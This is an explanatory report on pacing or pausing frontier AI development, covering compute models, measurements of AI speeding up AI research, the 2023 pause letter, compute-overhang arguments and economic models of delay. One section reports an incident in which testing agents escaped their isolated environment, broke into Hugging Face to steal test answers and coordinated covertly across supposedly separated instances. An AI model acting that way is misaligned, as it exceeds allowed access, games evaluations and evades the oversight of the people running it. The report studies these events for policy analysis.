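# Whether to slow AI development, or to slow it only in part while spending more on safety

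## What it means to slow AI development

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general AI models and the small number of companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Developers, governments and researchers disagree about how fast frontier development should go. Some would race because they want the benefits soon and expect a rival to get there first if they don't. Others would slow down sharply or stop until researchers know how to keep such systems under control. A third group would let development continue at a reduced pace while moving money and chips into safety work. These positions overlap. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, for instance, proposes a temporary stop as a stopgap, followed by partial slowing.

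In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues for slowing AI development. He lists the usual worries: loss of control over AI systems, their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and severe economic disruption. Slowing would also postpone the usual hoped-for benefits he lists, which include cures for most major diseases within five to ten years and much faster economic growth. The value of a month's delay depends partly on the *hazard*, the chance per month that a catastrophe happens given that it has not happened yet. A hazard of 1 per cent a month gives about an 11 per cent chance of catastrophe over a year.

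### What sets the speed of progress

The most visible input is *compute*: the chips, data centres and electricity that companies use to train and run models. But a better training method can do the work of more chips, and engineers call such an improvement a compute multiplier. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, combines the two in one quantity:

effective compute = training compute × compute multipliers

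Since the terms multiply, their growth rates add. If chips and methods each contributed half of the growth, freezing training compute would halve the pace of progress.

Developing new methods takes research labour to come up with ideas and compute to test them. Cotra's simplest model gives these two inputs equal weight, so the rate of discovery rises with the square root of each (economists call this a Cobb-Douglas function). Halving either research labour or the compute for experiments would then slow discovery by about 30 per cent. Limiting any one input slows discovery by a smaller proportion than the cut itself, and companies will rely more on the inputs that aren't limited. Ideas also get harder to find, so the inputs have to keep growing to maintain the same pace.

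AI systems now do AI research alongside human researchers. *Recursive self-improvement* is the process in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research faster. It matters here because hiring people and building data centres take time, whereas each better model adds research labour at once.

People, chips and models can be devoted to either capability research or safety research. *Capability research* makes models more able, and includes training, experiments on algorithms and the generation of data. *Safety research* makes models less likely to cause harm, and includes alignment research, which aims to make them pursue what their developers intend. Much work does both, which complicates any rule meant to favour one over the other.

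### Ways of slowing, and who can use them

A *pause* is a complete stop to some defined kind of AI development for a period. Existing models can stay on sale. In the version the AI Futures Project describes, a government would make companies use all their compute to serve customers, leaving none for training. The group concedes that this would not stop all progress, because companies could stockpile training data beforehand and their engineers would go on making models cheaper to run. A pause also risks a *compute overhang*, meaning compute that builds up while development is held back and lets development jump suddenly when the limit ends.

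*Pacing* means deliberately developing more capable AI more slowly than would otherwise happen, without necessarily stopping. Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting, while the AI Futures Project counts a temporary halt as a form of pacing.

Delaying a model's release is a much weaker measure, because the company can still use the model in-house, including to build the next one. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic judged a new model too dangerous to release, as Kai Williams reported in an article that Fred Talks (2026) reprinted.

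Restricting particular uses can close that gap. A *waiting period*, for example, bars a company from using a model to build its successor until a fixed time after the model is trained. A regulator could also allow a risky use only once the company has made a *safety case*, a structured argument, open to outside assessment, that a system's risk is below a stated level.

A company can adopt any of these measures on its own at any time, but this would be *unilateral restraint*, in which one company or country slows down while its rivals remain free to continue at full speed. Most advocates instead want a *common rule*, a limit that binds every competitor at once. An industry could agree on one, although Amodei warns that some forms of coordination are legally challenging and would need government support. A country can impose any of the four measures on the companies within its borders. The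 AI Futures Project thinks the United States could do so today with little preparation, and that Chinese developers would also slow down somewhat because they would have weaker American models to copy and weaker algorithms to steal. Only several countries together can bind the whole frontier, and they would need *verification*, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping to an agreed limit. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that the world lacks the tools for this and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

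### Why the question became urgent in 2026

An open letter had already called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023. A serious accident happened in 2026, and measurements of how fast frontier AI was advancing came a few months later.

The accident happened in July, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could turn software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says that the company had disabled some safeguards to see the models' full ability and had cut their test environment off from the internet. The models were running as agents, programs that take many steps on their own. They exploited an unknown flaw in an internal software store called Artifactory, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They did it to steal the answers to the test, according to Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental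 cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that roughly 700 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart took part. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that they coordinated over several days on an unsanctioned message board. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reported that OpenAI had failed to act on several warning signs, including agents using Artifactory to communicate in May and causing an outage there in early July. OpenAI calls the intrusion an unintended by-product of models trying to solve the test, and says that the safeguards on its public products would have caught it. The damage was small, but Amodei fears a more capable swarm that is no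 better aligned. An internal research model did most of the damage, so a delay in release would not have prevented it.

The measurements came in November from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates frontier models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, studying internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewing about fifteen members of staff. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into a single score. Since October 2025 the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judged that the pace of progress had doubled on well-specified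 tasks, though it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and it tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) sets out the weak points. The measured speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the data include other companies' models. The redactions in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) are a bigger obstacle for outsiders. The report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative, along with the reasons for the 80 per cent figure.

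A possible rival explanation for the speed-up of late 2025 is that Anthropic got a one-off gain that OpenAI had already got in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier acceleration, of 90 per cent, to April 2024, about when companies began to train models by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of running comments that its pseudonymous writer began in 2024, points out that this was really an acceleration at OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no such jump until late 2025, when they showed one of about the same size. METR itself thinks that factors other than AI influenced the late-2025 speed-up. The disagreement is about what has kept it going since, which the public data cannot settle.

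If METR is right, AI must be speeding up researchers by far more than a factor of two. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, argues that because training compute did not speed up, methods had to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Methods improve only with the square root of research labour, so labour had to speed up four to nine times, or around ten times after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa gives a more cautious estimate. He infers a gain above twofold from coding agents alone, based on Anthropic's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. On Cotra's numbers, taking AI out of the research would cut the rate of discovery by about two thirds, so AI's own labour is an obvious target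 for anyone who wants to slow frontier development.

METR's other finding is that the *pretraining loss* of OpenAI's models has begun to fall faster. Pretraining, a model's first and longest stage of training, teaches it to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In November OpenAI published the loss for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026), with Tom Cunningham, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

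A sevenfold change in loss is not a sevenfold change in ability. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Broader capability indexes show no matching break for OpenAI. To explain the gap, METR suggested on 5 December that models may differ in how well they use longer outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The kink may also have a mundane cause. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of saved-up research and spare compute at once. That would be an unplanned compute overhang, and little evidence that AI is speeding up research.

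The AI Futures Project tracks several milestones in AI development. An *Automated Coder* is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. A *Superhuman AI Researcher* makes the company's human research staff similarly dispensable, even if they are the best in the world. *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* beats top human experts at virtually every task. The *takeoff period* is the time between AI that automates AI engineering and AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. The group has used a year and a half as an illustrative length for this period if development continues at full speed.

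Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that in April the group's Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The forecasts hardly changed in August. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) then calculated from METR's assessment that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast. Under even the most aggressive version of their August model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4 per cent. They all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, and put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

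Their methods give dates more than a year apart, from February 2027 for the full model to mid-2028 for a simple extrapolation of how much faster staff say they work. They published in a hurry and admit the modelling may contain errors. They also name METR's assessment as the biggest single reason for the change, so the doubts about that assessment, including those about its redactions, apply to the forecasts too. But one method assumes no further speed-up from automation. It extends the recent pace in a straight line and still predicts a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic's jump was a one-off, that faster pace remains.

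## The six-month pause proposed in 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, made the first widely noticed demand for a slowdown in March 2023. Its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month, and to wait at least six months before resuming. Under the proposal, the pause should be public and verifiable and include every key developer, and governments should impose it if companies could not arrange it quickly. During the pause, companies and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. Work on existing models could continue.

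The open letter did not define "more powerful than GPT-4". *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), published within days, suggested using the total computation in a training run as a proxy. An inspector can measure computation, but a company with better methods can build a more capable model under the same limit.

Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatures on the first day, including those of Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The total later reached 31,810. No major developer paused in response. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause", but added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5. In May he told the US Senate that it had no plans to start within six months, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023).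 Six months was too short to constrain OpenAI, which was between large training runs and already expected to do roughly what the letter asked with its next big model. Google, meanwhile, went on building a rival model, Gemini.

A year later Anthony Aguirre, who organised the letter, wrote in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that the companies had if anything sped up. He had already changed his aim, telling Axios in *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) that a coming British summit was the best hope for "slowing down" AI. The same article credits the letter with making it normal to voice deep fears about AI. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that the letter was "virtue signaling" and that its authors had lost the trust of AI developers because of it. In the year after the letter, the United States issued an executive order on safety testing, 28 countries signed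 a declaration at the British summit, and the European Parliament passed the AI Act. It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused, since the European Union had proposed its act in 2021.

The institute has changed its own demand too. Its 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, with 134,015 signatures, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that has no time limit and would last until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support.

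### Grace's case that slowing was possible

Three months before the letter, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts asked in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) why people who feared extinction from AI so rarely considered slowing it down. She wrote that they had spent a decade and a half trying to design a safe superintelligence, yet dismissed slowing AI as too ambitious. Some didn't want to antagonise friends at AI companies. Others hoped to live to see the benefits, or associated slowing with sabotage. Grace also suspected that they tended to treat any delay that couldn't last forever as worthless.

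Against the claim that technology is unstoppable, she argues that societies hold back valuable technologies all the time. From the 1970s to the 2000s, US regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that killed about 500,000 people a year. Hardly any country pursues human cloning or genetic enhancement, although a country might gain by it and no explicit agreement forbids it. Countries' similar fears, along with stigma and local laws, were enough to hold them back. Critics doubt that the comparison applies to AI. Nora Belrose argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that AI's military value would far exceed that of chemical weapons, which countries did agree to ban.

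Others told Grace that if one side slowed, a less careful side would win. She replied with a simple game. Each of two players decides whether to build advanced AI. Building costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. But if anyone builds, there is a probability *p* that both lose 10 units in a catastrophe. The best move then depends on *p*:

- If the rival holds back, building is worth 9 − 20*p* and holding back is worth 0, so building pays only when *p* is below 45 per cent.
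- If the rival builds, building is worth −1 − 10*p* and holding back is worth −10, so building pays until *p* reaches 90 per cent.

Grace works through the case of 50 per cent, where each player does best by copying the other. If the two trust each other, both can hold back without either wanting to cheat. The numbers are invented, as she says, and extinction would be far worse than losing ten times a research budget. Both players in the model also agree on *p*. In practice, a developer who thinks the danger is small will build, and a worried rival may then have reason to build too.

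In a second model, developers divide their effort between safety and capability. Grace found a case in which a developer's best policy was to put all its effort into safety, even though its rival put in none and the chance of doom from unaligned AI was only 7 per cent. That result depends on half of the safety work also protecting the rival's system. If the rival ignores the research, this policy loses its advantage.

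Grace guessed that persuading the ten most relevant leaders of AI labs would be enough for "a decent slow-down". Something close to a test came in May 2023, when Altman and other leading figures who had not signed the pause letter signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, as reported in Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023). Their companies went on as before. The statement committed them to little, but this suggests that leaders can accept the danger and still keep going while their rivals do. The neglect Grace described has ended, though. By 2026 Anthropic's chief executive and more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies were calling for ways to slow down.

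### What the debaters of 2023 wanted

In September 2023, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted an online debate about pausing AI. Nearly all the participants thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about what a pause meant and whether it would help. Scott Alexander sorted their views in *Pause For Thought*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten.

None of the participants defended the simple six-month pause, although many had signed the letter. Alexander called it a compromise that people signed to show support for various stronger positions. Most people expected companies to need more than six months before their next big training run even without a pause, and Altman's statements support this for OpenAI.

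A second group wanted to pause later, when models came close to being dangerous. An anonymous researcher at a major AI company argued for a pause that would begin only when a model met some condition. Safety researchers would then have stronger models to study, and the leading developers could use their lead to work on safety. A developer two years ahead of its rivals could pause for just under two years and still finish first. But it is hard to know when danger is close and how large the lead is. David Manheim and Thomas Larsen wanted a regulator to make such judgements, using tests of whether a model could hack computers or spread copies of itself. A sufficiently deceptive model might pass those tests, or do damage during them.

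Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about superintelligence for twenty years, refused to sign the letter because it asked for too little. In TIME he called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. Under his proposal, countries would track every AI chip sold and keep lowering the ceiling on training compute as methods improved. He said they should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. He thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years. Rob Bensinger defended a total stop in the debate. *We're not ready* describes a possible course of small advances with pauses between them, possibly over decades.

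Belrose opposed any pause. She argued that researchers learn to align models by testing ideas on them, and that a pause would leave them with nothing stronger than GPT-4 to work with. In her view, the theories they developed before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when they had no general system to experiment on, were of little help and often misleading. She also expected a pause to drive research underground or into countries with looser rules. Matthew Barnett feared that a temporary pause might never end, as happened with the ban on above-ground nuclear tests.

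Since nobody paused, later events tested only some of these predictions. Companies have trained many models stronger than GPT-4 without a global catastrophe, and even Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. But Belrose also wrote that GPT-4 could hardly be more aligned and that alignment research was going well. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 suggests that the methods she praised have not kept up with more capable systems. GPT-4 could not have carried out such an attack, which supports the case for studying stronger models and pausing later.

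### The compute overhang objection

Belrose and others also argued that a pause could make later progress dangerously sudden. Suppose the compute available for the largest training run is 1 unit today and doubles every six months. If a pause forbids any run larger than 1 unit while suppliers keep making chips and companies keep building data centres, a company will have 2 units ready to use after six months and 4 after twelve.

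If the company can use all of this at once, it returns to its old path on the day the pause ends, and the 8-unit model still arrives in month 18. Only models due during the pause come late, and the size of its runs jumps twofold or fourfold instead of growing gradually. But if each run depends on lessons from the one before, the company may have to resume from 1 unit at the old rate, which would make the full delay permanent. In an intermediate case, it doubles the size of its runs every three months until it catches up.

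| After the pause | 8-unit model after a six-month pause | 8-unit model after a twelve-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| Uses all spare compute at once | Month 18, no delay | Month 18, no delay |
| Doubles every three months until it catches up | Month 18, no delay | Month 21, three months late |
| Resumes at the old rate | Month 24, six months late | Month 30, twelve months late |

The length of the delay also depends on training methods. Suppose better methods normally contribute as much to progress as extra compute does, and a twelve-month pause stops all work on them. When the pause ends, the spare compute immediately makes up half of the lost progress, leaving a six-month delay. If researchers keep improving methods with small models during the pause, the delay is shorter.

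The overhang also depends on how much compute accumulates during the pause. Belrose used the price-performance of chips, which had doubled every two and a half years and would improve sixteenfold in ten. At that rate, the compute that a given budget buys would grow by only about 15 per cent in a six-month pause. For compute to double every six months, companies would have to keep buying chips and building data centres, which they would do only if revenue from customers covered the cost or if they expected the pause to end soon.

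Zach Stein-Perlman argued in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) that a limit leads to a burst of progress only if it ends suddenly or companies evade it, and if progress can then catch up. He thought progress was unlikely to catch up fully, because companies learn from intermediate models and earn money from them. A government could also raise the limit in steps instead of removing it all at once. Belrose doubted that politicians would manage such an orderly process while rivals were catching up.

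Few technologies are known to have caught up rapidly after an outside interruption. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searches several hundred graphs of technological progress for such cases. The closest match is the land speed record, which barely moved between 1939 and 1963 and then rose sharply once drivers could get jet engines, though not quite to its earlier trend. Temporary bans tend to stay in some form, investors and talented people leave, and the industry that makes the key input loses a customer. That loss would be large for AI, because AI companies buy a large share of advanced chips. The faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026 may be an example of catch-up within AI, if gw's explanation of it is right.

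Even where an overhang exists, it may only make a pause less useful. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* distinguishes this from the stronger claim that the pause does net harm, which is true only if the sudden jump reduces safety by more than the extra time improves it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) calculates the effect of a pause in which nobody learns anything. Such a pause adds risk from the existing AI model during the wait, but faster progress afterwards shortens the time spent with the more dangerous models that follow. The two effects cancel if the pause begins in month 12.8, while an earlier pause lowers total risk and a later one raises it. This result depends on the assumption that progressing twice as fast makes each month only twice as dangerous. If the danger grows faster than that, as people who worry about overhangs think, even an early pause could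 add risk.

Altman used the overhang argument in 2023 to justify moving fast, then hurried to build far more computing hardware, according to *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. His conduct doesn't refute the argument, but it reveals a gap, because moving fast while chips are scarce prevents an overhang only if fast progress doesn't cause companies to order more chips.

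### A pause by one side or by both

Three years later, Alexander complained that people still confused a pause by America alone with a pause that China would join. His *Every Debate On Pausing AI* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) is an imaginary argument in which a supporter proposes a pause that both countries would keep and could verify. The opponent keeps replying that China would race ahead if America stopped alone. He ignores the better objections the supporter offers him, such as that China might refuse to sign or might cheat. To back up the supporter, Alexander quotes the campaign group Pause AI, which asks for a treaty that China signs too, and Yudkowsky, who writes that no country should stop alone and fall behind.

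Alexander is right about these campaigners, and the 2023 letter also called for all key actors to pause. But the confusion has some basis. When people asked the Future of Life Institute whether other countries would catch up, it answered that six months was too short for that, which defends a pause that some countries might not join. A pause in which a developer uses its lead to work on safety can also be one-sided, as Alexander noted in 2023. And in 2026 the AI Futures Project argued that the United States could usefully slow its own companies first.

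Even a pause that both sides keep has a weakness, because an overhang builds up as their compute grows. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a mutual pause in which a rival would need 12 months to catch up at the start, but less than six after two years.

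## What a delay would gain and what it would cost

Even a decision-maker with no rivals would have to choose how long to wait. Waiting gives safety researchers more time, but it postpones the benefits of better models and prolongs people's exposure to existing ones. Economists and philosophers have modelled this choice, and their answers range from launching at once to waiting for centuries.

### Whether safety research needs stronger models

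Delay gains little if safety research can advance only as fast as the models it studies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out this argument in *Against racing to AGI*, although they oppose racing. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the most competent people at every cognitive task.) Researchers want to align AGI, and what they learn from weaker systems may not carry over. Advanced models can also do alignment research. OpenAI once planned to build an automated researcher of about human ability and have it align more powerful systems, and Google DeepMind hopes that AI will improve or even replace human oversight. If safety progress comes mainly from better models, delaying capability by a year also delays safety by a year, and people face the same risk from the same system a year later.

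Amodei thinks nobody could have used extra time well in 2023, because that year's models could not act coherently in the world and weren't capable of much deception or hacking. He writes that studying their alignment risks was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. But he calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well and what goes wrong otherwise. In his view, an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

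During a slowdown, researchers could still study every model they already have and use those models as assistants. The only loss would be that they get the next model later. So the disagreement is about how long researchers will keep learning new things from today's models, and how much of what they learn will apply to stronger ones. Amodei's "year or two" is a judgement about both. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe.

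### Gan's model of the takeoff period

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, shows what follows if one assumes a figure. Before he adds rivals in a racing game, he follows a single developer through the takeoff period. Three quantities change as it goes on:

- **Compute** doubles every six months. At full speed the developer puts 50 per cent of it into capability research and 5 per cent into safety research, and serves customers with the rest.
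- **Capability**, *F*, rises from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at Top-Expert-Dominating AI. Its pace grows with the square root of the compute in capability research. Better models also speed up the research, so that the same compute produces progress ten times as fast at the end as at the start.
- **Safety knowledge**, *S*, starts at 0 and grows by about 0.086 a month at full speed. It keeps protecting people against all later models.

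Together they determine the hazard, here of losing control of AI for good:

hazard = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × pace] × e^(−*S*)

The first term, *h*(*F*), is what Gan calls state hazard, the danger that a model of capability *F* poses to people in every month it exists. The second is step hazard, the danger of moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. A developer that takes longer to make the same gain in capability spreads the same total step hazard over more months, but adds months of state hazard. Safety knowledge, *S*, reduces both hazards in the same proportion, and adding 0.69 to *S* halves them.

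The cumulative hazard *H* is the hazard added up over the whole takeoff period, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). Gan assumes that the period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, which corresponds to an *H* of 1.386. The duration and the probability are scenario assumptions from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, not his own estimates.

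Suppose the developer halts capability research for a year at the start, keeps up its usual safety research, and then follows its original path a year late. Twelve months of safety research add 1.03 to *S*. Since e^(−1.03) is about 0.36, every later hazard falls to 36 per cent of what it would have been, and *H* falls from 1.386 to 0.493. The year of waiting adds only 0.018 to *H*, because the first model is not yet very dangerous. The total is 0.511, which gives a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe.

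The 40 per cent is also a judgement by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the figure of 0.086 so that a year's wait would produce it. If safety research were half as productive, the same calculation would give 57 per cent. If it achieved nothing, the result would be 76 per cent, slightly worse than not waiting. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25 per cent and safety research had its original productivity, a year's wait would lower that chance to 10 per cent.

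*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, also by Gan, gives a formula for what one more month of pausing is worth at any point:

value of a month = (knowledge gained in the month × hazard still ahead) − hazard of standing still

At the start, the benefit of pausing is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 per month, so a month's wait removes about 0.117 of cumulative hazard. The benefit shrinks as development continues, because the current model becomes more dangerous and less hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. From month 15.9, pausing raises the risk. At month 17, another month's wait would remove about 0.06 of hazard and add about 0.18. A developer that moves its capability compute into safety research during the pause learns 2.16 times as fast, so the first month removes 0.255 and pausing remains worthwhile until month 16.7. If it instead uses all its compute to serve customers, pausing stops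 being worthwhile at month 14.8.

Slowing down delays the end of the takeoff period less directly than pausing does. Halving the share of compute in capability research moves the end only from month 18 to month 22.1, because compute keeps growing and pace depends on its square root. Near full speed, each month of delay gained this way removes about 0.11 of cumulative hazard through extra knowledge and adds about 0.03 through longer exposure. If the takeoff period lasted nine months instead, the longer exposure would add about 0.06, and the net reduction would be little more than half as large. Without any safety learning, slowing down adds risk at every speed.

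Gan calculates the speed a single decision-maker would set for all the companies to maximise their long-run profits, discounted at 3 per cent a year. At that speed, the takeoff period lengthens to 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 6 per cent. If the chance at full speed is only 25 per cent, his equations give a takeoff period of about 48 months and reduce the chance to just under 4 per cent.

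Those profits don't include what customers lose. Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that slower capability research makes customers wait longer, both for better models and for the compute that a developer will free for them when that research ends.

### Growth against disaster

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how fast an economy should adopt a technology that raises productivity but might prove disastrous. Society does not know whether a disaster is possible, but becomes more confident that it is not as time passes without one. A sector that adopts early may be unable to switch back if disaster comes. Gradual adoption is therefore best, usually slow at first and faster later.

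For each sector there is a maximum harm, *L*, that makes adoption worthwhile. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024) gives it as:

*L* = α + (ρ − *gN*) × [(α − e^(−*q*)) / (μλη) − e^(−*q*) / (ρ − *gO*)]

Here α is the output from each unit of the new technology's quality, and e^(−*q*) is the old technology's quality as a fraction of the new one's. The new technology improves at rate *gN* and the old one at rate *gO*, and ρ is the discount rate. The yearly chance of lasting harm is μλη, the product of the probability that a disaster is possible at all (μ), the rate at which one would then occur (λ), and the chance that the sector could not switch back (η).

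Suppose, with invented numbers, that α is 1, the old technology is half as good as the new one, ρ is 6 per cent, *gO* is 2 per cent and μλη is 2 per cent. If the new technology improves by 3 per cent a year, *L* is 1.375. If it improves by 5 per cent, *L* falls to 1.125. A sector facing possible harm worth 1.25 times the technology's output should adopt it in the first case and wait in the second. Acemoglu and Lensman's most surprising result is that when damage is large and grows in proportion to productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt more slowly, because the harm that society might be stuck with grows faster too. If years without a disaster halve μ, *L* rises to 2.125 in the 3 per cent case and more sectors should adopt.

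Companies left to themselves adopt AI too fast because they don't bear all the harm. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports a tentative proposal to tax machine learning and limit its use in particular sectors. But slower adoption in hospitals or banks would not stop a developer from using its own models to build better ones. The case for going slowly also assumes that society learns about the danger by waiting. Gan notes that models in which society learns from adoption generally favour faster adoption. Amodei and his opponents have a similar disagreement over whether researchers can learn enough without building the next model.

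Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers the extreme case in which the possible harm is human extinction. In his model AI raises consumption by *g* a year, and every year of using it carries a chance δ that everyone dies. Society should keep using AI until

*v*(*c*) = *g*/δ

where *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so *v* is roughly 6 today. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and need extra money less.

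Jones sets *g* at 10 per cent, several times the normal rate of growth, and first sets δ at 1 per cent. Society should then run AI until *v* reaches 10. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, that takes 40 years, makes people 55 times richer and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. But economists often assume that extra consumption loses its value faster. Under a standard version of that assumption, society should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57 per cent at a 4 per cent risk of extinction. Even unlimited wealth would then make life only a sixth better than now, so it could justify a one-off extinction risk of no more than one in seven. If δ is 2 per cent, society should not run AI at all under either assumption.

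The size of the population and the weight given to the future cancel out of Jones's condition. If there are more future people, extinction destroys more, but more people also enjoy the growth. His basic model also leaves out safety research, so a pause in it could gain nothing. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extends the model to let safety improve during a pause, and Houlden's corrected calculations show that some pause is best for certain parameter values.

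Jones makes one large exception to his caution. If AI greatly reduced deaths from other causes, people might reasonably accept a large risk of extinction, because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does.

### Lives lost while waiting

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, bases his whole argument on that exception. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and reversing ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, while others compare it to Russian roulette.

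He counts only people who are alive now. They can expect to live another 40 years on average without superintelligence, and he assumes 1,400 with it, which is how long people would live if everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it immediately is then better than never launching it if the chance that it kills everyone is below

1 − (*q0* × *m1*) / (*q1* × *m0*)

where *m0* and *m1* are the yearly death rates before and after (1/40 and 1/1,400), and *q0* and *q1* are the quality of life before and after. With equal quality the limit is 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33 per cent, so most of this tolerance for risk comes from the assumption that AI can all but abolish ageing.

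Never launching is an extreme alternative, and Bostrom's next model lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. If the risk starts at *p0* and falls at a continuous rate *r*, the best delay in years is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p0*(*m0* + *r*) / (*m0* − *m1*)]

or zero if this comes out negative. Put differently, people should launch as soon as the risk has fallen to (*m0* − *m1*)/(*m0* + *r*). A risk of 50 per cent that falls by a tenth each year would justify waiting 9.4 years, by which time it would be about 19 per cent. The table sets that launch threshold beside the waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

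| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait if the risk is now 20% | Wait if it is now 50% | Wait if it is now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

When safety improves by only 1 per cent a year, people should launch even at a 50 per cent risk that everyone dies, because most of them would die of something else before the risk fell much. Rapid progress also shortens the wait, because the work is soon done. The wait is longest when safety improves slowly but still fast enough to be worth waiting for.

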